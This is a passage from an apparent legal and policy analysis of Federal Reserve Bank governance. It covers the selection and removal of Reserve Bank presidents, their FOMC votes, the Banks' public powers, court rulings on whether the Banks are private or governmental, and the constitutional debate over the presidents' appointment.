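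In mid-2026 Trump's appointees held three of the Board's seven seats, and all three had said the Fed's independence in monetary policy was important, according to Marte and Mohsin. When one of them, Christopher Waller, was asked in April about firing Reserve Bank presidents over their views on rates, he answered, "Well, that's not the design of the system. Period," according to econreporter. Jerome Powell, who has stayed on the Board after finishing as chair, said such removals would be "the beginning of the end" of independent monetary policy.

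Warsh had promised before becoming chair to "break some heads" at the Fed, and while the Senate was considering the nomination, the Reserve Banks' general counsels conferred about how easily a Board majority could remove their presidents. Richardson was less worried. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of its conference, he argued that the system had worked as designed against Trump's recent pressure on Powell, because a President cannot control the Fed without help from the Senate and the Supreme Court. But the courts would be helping if they adopted the letter-only reading of section 11(f), so Wilcox's concern remains.

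### Proposals to change the selection

Critics of the present system disagree about who should have more influence over the presidents. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, object that private banks and other local interests control the Reserve Banks without a democratic mandate. (Stephen Miran later voted for the reappointments.) They propose to nationalize the Reserve Banks and let each district's state governors choose the directors. The directors would still appoint the president, and all twelve presidents would vote at every FOMC meeting.

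In exchange, the President of the United States would be able to dismiss Board members at will. Katz and Miran call this arrangement "monetary federalism". The seven Board members under the President's control would be outnumbered by twelve Reserve Bank presidents whom the President had not chosen, so the White House could not dictate interest rates through the Board alone.

The plan depends heavily on how the dispute over section 11(f) is resolved. If the Board kept its power to remove Reserve Bank presidents and could do so just by sending a letter, a President could pack the Board and then use it to remove the twelve presidents who hold the other votes. Congress would have to prevent this for the plan to work. One premise of the plan has also weakened since 2024. Katz and Miran thought there was a significant chance that the Supreme Court would let a President dismiss the entire Board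 under existing law, but the Court upheld the governors' protection in Trump v. Cook.

Congress has not adopted the plan. Under the U.S. Code as of August 31, 2026, member banks still choose the Class A and Class B directors.

Judge and Levy, a law professor and an economist who defend the regional system, concede in a newspaper article that the Reserve Banks' mix of public and private would create a "democracy deficit" if the Banks had too much power. But they argue that the Banks are a useful counterweight to the Board in Washington. In *Update On Federal Reserve Bank Operations*, Waller (2026) similarly told the Hoover conference that the regional design supports the Fed's independence by bringing a full range of views into its discussions. That argument holds only if presidents can disagree with the Board without losing their jobs.

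In a narrower proposal, Bessent and Hassett have suggested that a candidate for president should have lived in the district for at least three years. The Act requires Class C directors to have lived in their district for two years, but it has no such rule for presidents. Bessent has said that the change could need an act of Congress. As of June 2026 it was still a suggestion, and the Atlanta Fed had been looking for candidates nationwide.

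A sympathetic majority on the Board could probably get the same result without Congress. The Board can reject any candidate without giving a reason, so it could turn down anyone who had not lived in the district for three years.

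## The public powers of Reserve Banks and their legal status

Reserve Banks have five main public powers. Their presidents vote on the FOMC, and the Banks carry out its market trades, lend to commercial banks, examine them, and run the accounts that commercial banks use to pay one another. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Board generally makes policy and the Reserve Banks carry it out, except that the FOMC decides monetary policy. A Reserve Bank's discretion varies widely from one power to another.

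| Power | Who decides | Source of the authority | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the FOMC | Each voting president | The Federal Reserve Act | No one can change a vote, but other members can outvote it |
| Market trades | The FOMC | The FOMC's instructions | The FOMC |
| Ordinary loans to banks | The Reserve Bank | The Act, under the Board's rules | The Board, through its rules and its control of the interest rate |
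| Bank examinations | The Board, though Reserve Bank staff do most of the work | Mostly delegation from the Board | The Board, and one governor can demand a review |
| Payment accounts | The Reserve Bank | The Act, under the Board's guidelines | The Board, to a disputed extent |

### How five presidents can decide a vote

Congress gave Reserve Bank presidents their votes on the FOMC directly, in the 1935 Act, so the votes do not come from the Board. Section 11(k) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Board to delegate work to Reserve Banks, but not work that mainly concerns monetary and credit policy.

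The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has the final say over open market operations, according to *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Neither the Board nor the President can reverse the committee's decisions. The Board might be able to dismiss a Reserve Bank president over a vote, depending on how courts read section 11(f), but the vote would still count. A Reserve Bank's directors may also dismiss its officers "at pleasure", though the Office of Legal Counsel thinks the law can require the Board's approval if the officer sits on the FOMC.

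The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026) give the presidents some further protection by requiring a quorum of seven members, including at least one from a Reserve Bank. If fewer than seven members are in office, those in office make a quorum.

This rule would obstruct a Board majority that dismissed all five voting presidents to win 4 to 3. Seven governors would still be in office, so the exception would not apply, and the committee could not do business without a Reserve Bank member. The majority would first need at least one cooperative president on the committee. It could not easily change the rule in advance, because the rule belongs to the FOMC, not the Board.

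Reserve Bank presidents dissent fairly often. In July 2026 the committee voted 9 to 3 to leave interest rates unchanged. The three dissenters, Beth Hammack of Cleveland, Neel Kashkari of Minneapolis and Lorie Logan of Dallas, were all presidents who wanted an increase (Rosenberg and Rainey, *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight*, 2026).

In October the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged again (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). Hammack dissented again, joined by Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to dismiss. No governor and Reserve Bank president had dissented together since 1992 (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Most governors were in the majority both times, so the presidents did not change either result.

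The Reserve Bank presidents could change the outcome of a Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) vote if the governors were closely split. Suppose the FOMC's target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, is 3.5 to 3.75 percent, and a member proposes raising it by a quarter of a percentage point. Three governors vote for the increase and four vote against, so the Board alone would reject it. All five voting Reserve Bank presidents support it, and the increase passes by 8 to 4.

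The presidents do not have to be unanimous to defeat the Board's majority, but four of the five must agree.

| Presidents for the increase | Total for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 to 4 | Rates rise |
| 4 | 7 to 5 | Rates rise |
| 3 | 6 to 6 | No change |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | No change |

(A tie defeats a proposal under ordinary voting rules.)

When all twelve members vote, a proposal needs seven votes to pass. The five presidents, voting together, need at least two governors to pass a proposal but only one to block it, because a 6 to 6 tie defeats it. If all seven governors support a proposal, the presidents cannot stop it.

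The four governors who lost the vote on the increase would still control the interest rate that the Fed pays on banks' reserves, because the Board alone sets it. In January 2026 the Board kept that rate at 3.65 percent while the FOMC kept its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Decisions Regarding Monetary Policy Implementation* (2026). Banks have little reason to lend to each other for much less than they can earn at the Fed, so the federal funds rate tends to stay close to the rate on reserves. In January it was just below.

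After losing 8 to 4 on the FOMC, the four governors could vote 4 to 3 on the Board to leave the rate on reserves at 3.65 percent, below the new target range of 3.75 to 4 percent. The FOMC could respond by ordering the sale of securities, which would make reserves scarcer. It could also raise the rate on its overnight reverse repurchase agreements, through which the Fed in effect borrows from financial firms. These tools might well get the federal funds rate into the new range, but the Board and the FOMC would be working against each other.

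H.R. 6741, a 2018 bill that Congress did not enact, would have reduced this risk by letting the FOMC set the interest rate on certain reserves. Under current law, five presidents and a minority of the governors can choose the target for interest rates but do not control every tool for reaching it.

### Trading for the FOMC and the Treasury

After the FOMC votes, a Reserve Bank carries out the decision. Every January the committee chooses one Bank to trade for all twelve, and in 2026 it unanimously chose New York again. The New York Fed's trading desk buys and sells securities for a shared portfolio, the System Open Market Account. The FOMC also decides how to divide the account's profits and losses among the Reserve Banks.

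The FOMC picks the portfolio's manager and can dismiss the manager at any time, but its choice must be satisfactory to the New York Fed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, January 27–28, 2026* (2026), the committee selected Roberto Perli as manager and Julie Ann Remache as deputy on that condition, and the New York Fed later confirmed that it was satisfied.

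The trading desk also has some discretion over the trades themselves, within goals and limits that the FOMC sets and can change. By September 2026 the desk had paused its purchases to keep banks well supplied with reserves, and it planned to decide each month whether to resume them. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) record that the committee unanimously approved the desk's domestic trades after the fact.

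The same desk also works for the Treasury. When the United States and Japan acted jointly to support the yen in late July 2026, the New York Fed's traders carried out the American part "purely as fiscal agent", meaning that they handled the money and transactions on the government's behalf. They used the Treasury's money, not the FOMC's portfolio.

In this role the New York Fed carries out decisions that the White House controls, but when it trades for the FOMC, it acts for a committee that the White House does not control. The President therefore controls some of the New York Fed's work but not all of it.

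The Federal Reserve's rules allow a Reserve Bank to buy and sell government securities for its own account on its own judgment only during or after a national security emergency, and only if it cannot reach the FOMC or the committee cannot function. The permission ends once the committee is functioning and the bank can reach it again.

### Lending to banks

A Reserve Bank has more discretion as a lender. The Federal Reserve Act authorizes the Reserve Banks themselves to lend, under rules that the Board writes. If a commercial bank unexpectedly loses deposits and asks its Reserve Bank for $50 million overnight, it has no automatic right to the money. The Reserve Bank values the securities or loans that the commercial bank offers as collateral, judges whether the bank is likely to repay, and decides whether to lend.

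The Reserve Bank has much less control over the discount rate. Its directors must set the rate at least every fourteen days, but the Act makes their choice subject to the Board's "review and determination". The directors can therefore propose a rate the Board opposes, but they cannot put it into effect without the Board's approval.

Under section 13(3) of the Act, Reserve Banks may make emergency loans to borrowers other than banks only if the Board authorizes them in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally with at least five governors in favor. Since 2010, the Treasury Secretary has also had to approve these lending programs, so a President who opposed one could block it through the Secretary, even without any power over the governors.

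Reserve Bank presidents currently have no vote on whether to authorize emergency lending, although their banks make the loans. H.R. 6741 would have put all twelve presidents on the FOMC with the seven governors and required two-thirds of the committee to approve emergency lending. Approval would have taken thirteen of nineteen votes, so even a united Board would have needed the support of six presidents.

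### Examining banks

Congress gave most of the Fed's supervisory authority to the Board, which delegates much of the work to Reserve Banks under section 11(k) of the Federal Reserve Act. Reserve Bank examiners check a bank's loans, capital and management, and Reserve Banks approve some routine applications, such as certain mergers, on the Board's behalf. The Act also allows Reserve Banks to examine state-chartered member banks directly, but the Board must select or approve the examiners.

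The Board can take back what it has delegated. It must also review a delegated decision if even one governor votes for a review. If a Reserve Bank approves a merger that only one of the seven governors thinks is dangerous, that governor can bring the decision before the whole Board, which can overturn it by majority vote.

The Board can make good use of its power to overrule examiners only if it knows what they are doing. In 2014 a Senate subcommittee questioned William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, after a former examiner released recordings of colleagues discussing Goldman Sachs's policy on conflicts of interest. Hayes also cites an unpublished 2009 report for the New York Fed, which described its supervisors as too deferential to banks and willing to pursue only the most clear-cut problems.

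These episodes show a weakness of delegation. If examiners decide not to raise a problem, the governors may never learn there was a decision to review. The episodes concern one Reserve Bank, and they do not show that bankers on its board told examiners to be lenient.

### Running payment accounts

Reserve Banks also hold accounts for commercial banks and move money between them. When one bank sends another $1 million over Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, the sender's balance at its Reserve Bank falls by $1 million and the receiver's rises by the same amount. A bank without a Reserve Bank account usually has to pay another bank to make such payments for it.

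The Act allows Reserve Banks to accept deposits, and each one decides on applications for accounts in its district. In 2022 the Board issued guidelines on the risks Reserve Banks should consider, such as money laundering and danger to the payment system, but left individual decisions to them. Custodia Bank's lawsuit tested whether a Reserve Bank may refuse an account to a legally eligible bank.

The Board has general supervisory power over the Reserve Banks, so it can strongly influence these decisions even when it does not make them. It is less clear whether the Board could order a Reserve Bank to open or refuse a particular account.

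### Private in one case and governmental in another

If a Reserve Bank's van hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian must sue the Reserve Bank, as if it were a private company, and cannot sue the United States. But the state cannot tax the van, because the Reserve Bank is exempt as an instrument of the federal government.

These results are consistent because the courts were deciding different questions. Neither Congress nor the courts use a single definition of "government" for every law. A law on accidents determines who pays for careless driving, while a tax exemption keeps states from burdening federal work. In the main cases on Reserve Banks, the courts therefore examined different features of the same institutions.

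| Case | Legal question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Fleet Corp. v. Western Union (1928) | Is a federally owned shipping company a government department for telegraph rates? | Yes, but the Court said Reserve Banks are not departments |
| Lewis v. United States (1982) | Is a Reserve Bank a federal agency under the law on suing the government for accidents? | No |
| Starr International v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2014) | Does state company law limit a Reserve Bank's rescue of a firm? | No, because federal interests override it |
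| United States ex rel. Kraus v. Wells Fargo (2019) | Can lying to a Reserve Bank to get a loan count as defrauding the United States? | Yes |

The 1928 case was about whether the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a shipping company, qualified for the cheap telegram rate that an 1866 law gave government departments. Western Union argued that it did not. The Supreme Court held that it did, because the United States owned all the company's stock and used it to do the government's work. Justice Louis Brandeis contrasted the company with national banks and Reserve Banks, which he called "private corporations in which the Government has an interest".

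People who argue that the Fed is private often quote that line. But no Reserve Bank was a party to the case, and the Court did not need the comparison to decide it. Brandeis was explaining only that Reserve Banks were not "departments" under a law on telegrams because they had private stockholders.

In 1979, a vehicle belonging to the San Francisco Fed injured John Lewis. He sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal agencies and their employees. In Lewis v. United States, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the San Francisco Fed was not a federal agency under that Act. The test was whether the federal government controlled the bank's daily operations in detail. The court noted that the bank had its own board of directors, hired its own staff outside the civil service and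 carried its own liability insurance.

The court in Lewis accepted that Reserve Banks are federal instruments for tax purposes, under a broader test of whether an institution performs an important government function. In a 1974 tax case that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, another appeals court had called Reserve Banks "plainly and predominantly fiscal arms of the federal government". Lewis therefore gives much less support to the view that Reserve Banks are private in general than its description of them as "independent, privately owned and locally controlled" might suggest.

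Starr arose from the rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) in September 2008. With the Board's authorization, the New York Fed lent AIG up to $85 billion, and AIG gave up a stake of almost 80 percent, which a trust held for the Treasury. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, claimed that the New York Fed had taken control of AIG and then broken the duties that a controlling shareholder owes other shareholders under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated.

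The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the claim. Delaware law would have required the New York Fed to protect AIG's shareholders, but Congress had given the New York Fed emergency powers to protect the national economy. The court held that federal law had to prevail because these duties could conflict. The New York Fed's public function was enough to free it from a duty that a private lender in control of AIG might have owed, so the court did not need to decide whether it was a government agency for every purpose.

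Kraus concerned the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. Two whistleblowers alleged that Wells Fargo and banks it had taken over misrepresented their financial condition to Reserve Banks in order to borrow at low rates. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly on the grounds that Reserve Banks were not part of the government and lent their own money.

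The Second Circuit reinstated the case. The court agreed that Reserve Bank staff were not officers or employees of the United States under this law, but held that the Reserve Banks acted as its agents when they made these loans. Congress had created the Reserve Banks to lend on the country's behalf, under limits that Congress and the Board set. The court also treated the money as coming from the United States, because Congress gave the Fed the power to create it and the Treasury, which receives the Reserve Banks' excess earnings, would ultimately bear much of the loss from a fraudulent loan.

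Lewis and Kraus can both be right because a Reserve Bank's managers direct its drivers without daily instructions from Washington, while its lending is a job that Congress assigned to it and the Board regulates. The Banks' stock was privately owned in both cases. That ownership decided neither case, although it counted toward private status in Lewis.

The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook*, issued in June 2026, describes the Reserve Banks as "privately owned (and operated)" by the commercial banks of their districts. It also mentions their representatives' role in setting policy as one sign that Congress wanted to keep the Fed away from ordinary politics. But the case concerned the removal of a governor, and the Court did not rule on the Reserve Banks' legal status or overrule any of the earlier cases.

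"Privately owned" fairly describes the Reserve Banks' stock, but "operated" by commercial banks is harder to defend. Although member banks elect most of a Reserve Bank's directors, the bankers among those directors cannot vote on its president. The FOMC directs the Reserve Bank's trades, and the Board delegates supervisory work to it and reviews that work. A later court deciding the Reserve Banks' status would need to examine these arrangements and should not treat the word "operated" in Cook as decisive.

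### The Lebron test

The Constitution's protections for individuals mostly restrict the government, not private companies. If a Reserve Bank punished an employee for a political opinion, the employee could rely on the First Amendment only if the Bank counted as part of the government or was otherwise exercising government power. The Supreme Court's main test for whether a corporation counts as part of the government comes from Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), a case about Amtrak.

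The artist Michael Lebron had arranged to put a political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station, but Amtrak refused to display it. Amtrak argued that the First Amendment did not bind it because Congress had declared by law that it was not a government agency. The Court ruled that Congress could decide Amtrak's status under ordinary statutes but could not exempt it from the Constitution by declaring it nongovernmental.

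Under Lebron, a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, did so for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met all three conditions. The President appointed six of its nine directors, and the government, as a stockholder, chose two more.

The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railroad it had treated as private in 1974, because the government's power to choose most of Amtrak's directors was permanent. The government could choose most of Conrail's directors too, but only until the company had paid down enough of its federally backed debt.

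A Reserve Bank probably meets the first two conditions, because the Federal Reserve Act created it and Congress gave it public work to do. It fails the third because the Board has permanent authority to appoint only three of its nine directors, which is not a majority.

The Board's other powers make this result less clear-cut than it looks from the count alone. The Board can veto the choice of president, and the Office of Legal Counsel reads section 11(f) as allowing the Board to dismiss any director at will, including those elected by member banks. On that reading, the Board could keep dismissing elected directors until the banks chose people it liked. But the banks would still choose each replacement, and the third condition in Lebron is about the power to appoint.

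The Board's appointees have more power in choosing a president, where they normally have three of the six votes. If one Class B director could not vote because of a job at a company that owns a bank, the appointees would have three of five votes and control the decision, while remaining a minority of the whole board of directors.

A Reserve Bank may be governmental under the Constitution even if it fails the Lebron test. In Lebron, the Court held that meeting the three conditions was enough to make Amtrak governmental, but it did not say that every governmental body must meet them. In a second Amtrak case, in 2015, it looked beyond the company's official label to the "practical reality" of federal control. The Office of Legal Counsel cites both cases in discussing the Reserve Banks, notes that the banks have both private and governmental features, and leaves their overall status open.

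The comparison with Amtrak is limited because by 2015 the federal government owned most of Amtrak's stock and chose most of its board, whereas member banks own all the stock of the Reserve Banks. A court could more easily hold that a Reserve Bank acts for the government when it performs a particular task, such as examining a bank under delegated authority, than that the whole corporation is part of the government.

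Private status would make it harder to apply the First Amendment to a Reserve Bank's treatment of its staff, but it would invite the objection, known as private nondelegation, that Congress has given public power to a private body. Congress could bring the Reserve Banks within the Lebron test by letting the Board appoint two more of each bank's nine directors. Member banks would then elect four directors instead of six, even if they still owned all the stock.

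## The constitutional argument over Reserve Bank presidents' votes

A court could treat a Reserve Bank as a private company and still hold that its president occupies a federal office while voting on interest rates. The Appointments Clause would then apply to the five Reserve Bank presidents who vote, although neither the President nor the Senate helped choose them. Whether their votes are lawful depends on five questions.

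| Question | Main cases | Justice Department's answer | How secure the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a member of the FOMC an officer of the United States? | Buckley, Lucia | Yes | Fairly secure |
| Is a Reserve Bank president on the committee a principal or an inferior officer? | Edmond, Arthrex | Inferior | Open to serious doubt |
| Does the Board's approval count as appointment by a department head? | Hartwell, Free Enterprise Fund | Yes | Fairly secure |
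| Does approval as a bank president also cover the FOMC seat? | Shoemaker, Weiss | Yes | Secure |
| Do two layers of job protection separate the presidents from the White House? | Free Enterprise Fund | No | Depends on section 11(f) |

To win, a challenger must show that the presidents are officers and then defeat the Justice Department on any one of the other four questions.

Section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Board remove Reserve Bank officers, affects three of the answers. If the Board can dismiss a president for any reason, rather than only for a good one, the presidents' votes are easier to defend in court, but the presidents are less independent of the Board.

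### The bill behind the Justice Department's opinion

The most detailed defense of the votes is the 2019 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office had been reviewing H.R. 6741, the 2018 bill that would have put all twelve presidents on the FOMC and given the committee a say in emergency lending. The bill would also have let all nine directors of a Reserve Bank choose its president, restoring the vote that Class A directors lost in 2010.

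Today a full and united Board wins any vote by at least 7 to 5. Under the bill, the twelve presidents could have outvoted a united Board by 12 to 7, and ten of them could have passed an ordinary proposal. Defenders of the FOMC could no longer have argued that the President's nominees normally hold a majority.

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions do not bind the courts, still recommended raising no constitutional objection to the bill. It concluded that the presidents are inferior officers whom the Board lawfully appoints, and that this would be true whether they held five seats or twelve.

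In *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024), Tarullo, a former Fed governor, works through this reasoning to predict how the current Supreme Court would treat it. Tarullo does not think the Court should strike down the FOMC's structure and doubts that it would, but concludes that the Court's recent decisions, applied consistently, could well lead to that result.

### Is a seat on the FOMC a federal office?

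An officer holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. The president of the Cleveland Fed votes in 2026 and the president of the Chicago Fed in 2027, but the seat they share is permanent. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore treats the seat as a continuing position, which Tarullo finds reasonable.

Whether the presidents exercise significant authority is more controversial. In a 2016 book, the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown called the Reserve Banks "almost certainly unconstitutional" because their presidents sit on the FOMC. Daniel Hemel, a law professor, replied in *Maybe the Federal Reserve Banks Are Constitutional After All* that the presidents may not be officers.

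Hemel points out that Congress has chartered many organizations whose leaders are plainly not federal officers, including the Girl Scouts and the Society of American Florists and Ornamental Horticulturists. In Buckley, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to fill positions as it likes if their duties are far enough from administering and enforcing public law. Most people the Court has classed as officers judged cases, investigated, enforced the law or wrote rules. FOMC members vote on buying and selling securities, and their decisions move markets, as the investor Warren Buffett's decisions also do.

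Conti-Brown answered in *The Case for the Federal Reserve Banks' Constitutionality is Uneasy Indeed*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The dollar is fiat money, meaning nobody promises to exchange it for gold or anything else, so its value depends heavily on the FOMC's decisions. The committee also sets the terms on which foreign central banks can swap their own currencies for dollars. These swap lines involved $600 billion during the 2008 crisis, compared with $1.1 trillion in total federal discretionary spending that year.

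Conti-Brown's other example is the New York Fed's judgment in 2008 that the investment bank Lehman Brothers did not have good enough collateral for an emergency loan. The decision was very important, but it has little bearing on the presidents' votes because a Reserve Bank made it, not the FOMC. It might help show that running a Reserve Bank is itself a federal office, a question the Office of Legal Counsel left undecided.

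The comparison with Buffett leaves out that he has to buy bonds with money that already exists. When the Fed buys $1 billion of Treasury bonds, it pays by adding $1 billion of new money to the reserves of the sellers' banks. Tarullo calls this a direct use of the government's sovereign power to create money.

The Office of Legal Counsel cites the FOMC's power to issue binding regulations as further evidence of significant authority. Hemel has a better objection here, that the regulations mostly bind the Reserve Banks themselves and the committee does not give orders to private companies as a regulator does. Tarullo finds little in the case law to suggest that this distinction matters. In Lucia, Justice Sonia Sotomayor proposed defining an officer more narrowly, as someone who can make final, binding decisions for the government. Even that definition seems to cover the FOMC's voting members.

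It also makes no difference that the presidents are a minority. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that everyone who votes on a committee shares in its authority. Otherwise no member of even the most powerful committee would be an officer.

#### The example of the early national banks

Hemel also cites the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791. The Bank could borrow, lend, deal in gold and sell government securities, though it could not buy them. Its stockholders chose its directors and the directors chose its president, with no role for George Washington or the Senate. Many people thought the Bank was unconstitutional, but Hemel knows of no opponent who objected to how it chose its officers. The Congress that chartered it included several framers of the Constitution, so its members may not have regarded the Bank's officers as officers of the United States.

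Conti-Brown argues that the First Bank of the United States is a poor precedent because its supporters saw it as protection against fiat money, whereas the Fed manages fiat money.

Bamzai and Nielson (2025), in *Article II and the Federal Reserve*, argue that the First and Second Banks of the United States issued currency and influenced interest rates with many of the tools the Fed uses today. Lawyers of the time generally classed both as private corporations because private investors held stock in them, even though the banks served public purposes. Those lawyers also thought that some sovereign powers could never be given to a private company, but they did not count banking among those powers.

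On this reasoning, the five Reserve Bank presidents might make the FOMC private enough to fall outside the Appointments Clause. The committee's work fits the comparison fairly well because it trades securities and, unlike the Board, does not fine banks or write consumer protection rules. But its membership fits badly, because the FOMC has no stockholders and seven of its twelve members are federal officials when the Board is full. Bamzai and Nielson say only that the structure "might pass constitutional muster" if private representation is enough to make the whole committee private.

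The historical argument has grown stronger since Hemel made it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks in June 2026 when it upheld the governors' protection from removal. But the Constitution barely addresses removal, which leaves room for historical practice. It has a specific clause on appointments, and a court may be less willing to let practice override that clause.

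#### The trouble with calling the presidents private

Even if the presidents are not officers, their votes may be unlawful. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a delegation of federal power to private parties. Later decisions accepted private involvement as long as government officials had the final say. The governors usually have the final say on the FOMC, but when they split, the presidents can decide the result.

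In Melcher v. FOMC (1986), a federal trial judge accepted the argument that the presidents are private persons, but Tarullo doubts that today's Supreme Court would. The Court has twice disregarded Congress's "private" label for a body, once for Amtrak and once for a board that oversees auditors. The presidents are therefore probably officers, at least while they hold a vote.

### Principal or inferior officer?

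If the Reserve Bank presidents are principal officers, their votes are unlawful because the Senate never confirmed them. Tarullo calls whether they are principal officers by far the most difficult question, and the Justice Department's defense is weakest on this point.

The main test for whether an officer is inferior comes from Edmond v. United States (1997), a case about judges who heard appeals from Coast Guard courts-martial. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that an inferior officer has a superior, and that someone whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed must direct and supervise the officer's work "at some level". The importance of the job does not decide the matter, so the FOMC's power does not by itself make its members principal officers.

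In Edmond and later cases, courts have looked mainly at whether a superior can dismiss the officer and whether one can reverse the officer's decisions.

| Officials | Can a superior dismiss them at will? | Can someone above them reverse their decisions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard judges (Edmond, 1997) | Yes, but not to influence a case | Yes | Inferior |
| Copyright royalty judges (Intercollegiate Broadcasting, 2012) | Yes, once the court struck down their protection | Not directly | Inferior |
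| Patent judges (Arthrex, 2021) | Only from future panels, not from federal service | No, until the Court changed the system | Too much power for inferior officers |
| Reserve Bank presidents on the FOMC | Disputed | No | Undecided |

#### The case for inferior status

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Board is the presidents' superior, even though the Board cannot reverse the FOMC's decisions. The Office reads section 11(f) as letting the Board dismiss the presidents at will, and it argues that whoever can dismiss an officer can also direct that officer's work.

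The case about copyright royalty judges, who set the fees that broadcasters and others pay for music, supports this. The Librarian of Congress could not directly reverse the judges' decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule that they could be dismissed only for cause, and held that the Librarian's resulting power to dismiss them at will made them inferior officers.

Hemel adds that the presidents can use their authority on the FOMC only when they sit with the governors. Hemel admits that this is not a typical relationship between a superior and a subordinate but does not consider it obviously unconstitutional.

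#### The case for principal status

In *Is the Federal Reserve Constitutional?*, a Law & Liberty essay that predates the exchange with Hemel, Conti-Brown agrees that the Board supervises the presidents' work outside the FOMC. On the FOMC, however, a president's vote counts as much as a governor's. It is hard to see the presidents as the governors' subordinates there, because they can vote against the governors and win.

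Tarullo finds the Office of Legal Counsel's picture of the FOMC odd for a similar reason. If the Board may dismiss any president whose vote it dislikes, the five votes Congress gave the presidents are largely symbolic. Tarullo finds no sign that Congress intended this, or that presidents have since answered to the Board for their votes on monetary policy. The Board has, however, told Reserve Banks what to do on other matters. For example, it imposed new conflict-of-interest rules on them after a controversy over some presidents' securities trading.

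United States v. Arthrex, which the Supreme Court decided two years after the Justice Department's opinion, also helps the challengers. Administrative patent judges could cancel a patent, and no official nominated by the President could review their decision. The Court held that this was too much power for inferior officers. It gave the director of the Patent and Trademark Office the power to review the judges' decisions, rather than making the judges easier to dismiss. This suggests that being able to dismiss an officer afterwards may not be an adequate substitute for being able to reverse the officer's decision.

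But the Court decided Arthrex 5 to 4 and expressly left open how officers who do not judge cases should be supervised. An interest rate decision also differs from a patent ruling. The FOMC can reverse a rate increase at its next meeting, although it cannot undo the loans and trades that people made in the meantime. Unlike the cancellation of a patent, a rate increase affects the whole economy and does not take a right away from a particular person. A court might therefore accept looser supervision of the FOMC.

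#### When the presidents decide the result

The strongest evidence against inferior status comes from votes that the presidents decided. In June 1988 the Board's six members split 3 to 3 on whether to tighten monetary policy. All five Reserve Bank presidents sided with the chair, Alan Greenspan, so the committee voted 8 to 3 to tighten. If only the governors had voted, the tie would have left policy unchanged.

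The three governors who opposed the result could not have dismissed the presidents on their own, because dismissal requires a majority of the Board, and the three governors who had won had no reason to help. When the governors split evenly, the Board cannot use its removal power to control the presidents.

Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in 2015 about the president of Amtrak, whom the other members of the company's board chose. Alito suggested that anyone whose vote can determine a final decision cannot be an inferior officer. The government replied that the other board members could remove the president, but Alito thought the side that had won with the president's help would be unlikely to want to. No other justice joined the opinion, and it reached no firm conclusion, but its reasoning closely fits the 1988 vote.

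In December 1961, four of the seven governors dissented, but the chair's policy passed with the presidents' votes. This is a weaker example because the four did not agree on an alternative. One wanted to tighten policy more, two did not want to tighten at all, and one objected only to the method.

Vacancies on the Board of Governors can give the Reserve Bank presidents even more power. Conti-Brown notes that for a week at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, the FOMC had only four governors and five Reserve Bank presidents. The bank presidents could have outvoted all the governors, the only members nominated by the U.S. President.

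Tarullo thought it unlikely that Reserve Bank presidents would decide many votes, partly because governors so rarely dissented. Lisa Cook's dissent in October 2026 slightly weakens that reason. Even if such votes are rare, the Supreme Court has recently paid more attention to what a law allows than to how often it happens.

The Office of Legal Counsel also weighed the presidents' votes differently on two closely related questions. In deciding whether the presidents are officers, it gave weight to each member's vote and dismissed the fact that the governors could outvote them. It gave the vote much less weight in deciding whether they are principal officers, and relied instead on the Board's power to remove them. It concluded that they would remain inferior officers even with twelve of the nineteen votes, when they could outvote the Board that supervises them.

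In Custodia Bank's case about a payment account, a federal trial court held in 2022 that a Reserve Bank president was an inferior officer. The ruling gives only limited support to the Office of Legal Counsel's view. The Board has general supervisory power over Reserve Banks, and the court thought the Board might have taken part in the decision about Custodia's application, but the Board has no comparable power over a president's vote on interest rates.

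#### How the 2026 rulings affect this question

The Supreme Court's two decisions of June 2026 support different conclusions on this question. Courts that follow Slaughter's broad view of the President's removal power may be reluctant to find protection from removal in an unclear law, which would support the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of section 11(f). If the Board can dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents at will, they look more like inferior officers.

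In Cook, however, the Court treated the words "for cause" in the clause that protects governors as a real limit on removal. It rejected the argument that the President alone may decide what counts as cause, and noted that Congress had not authorized removal at will. A Reserve Bank president could argue that "cause" in section 11(f) of the same Act should also be a real limit. If a court agreed, the Board could not dismiss presidents over their votes, which would remove the main evidence that they have a superior.

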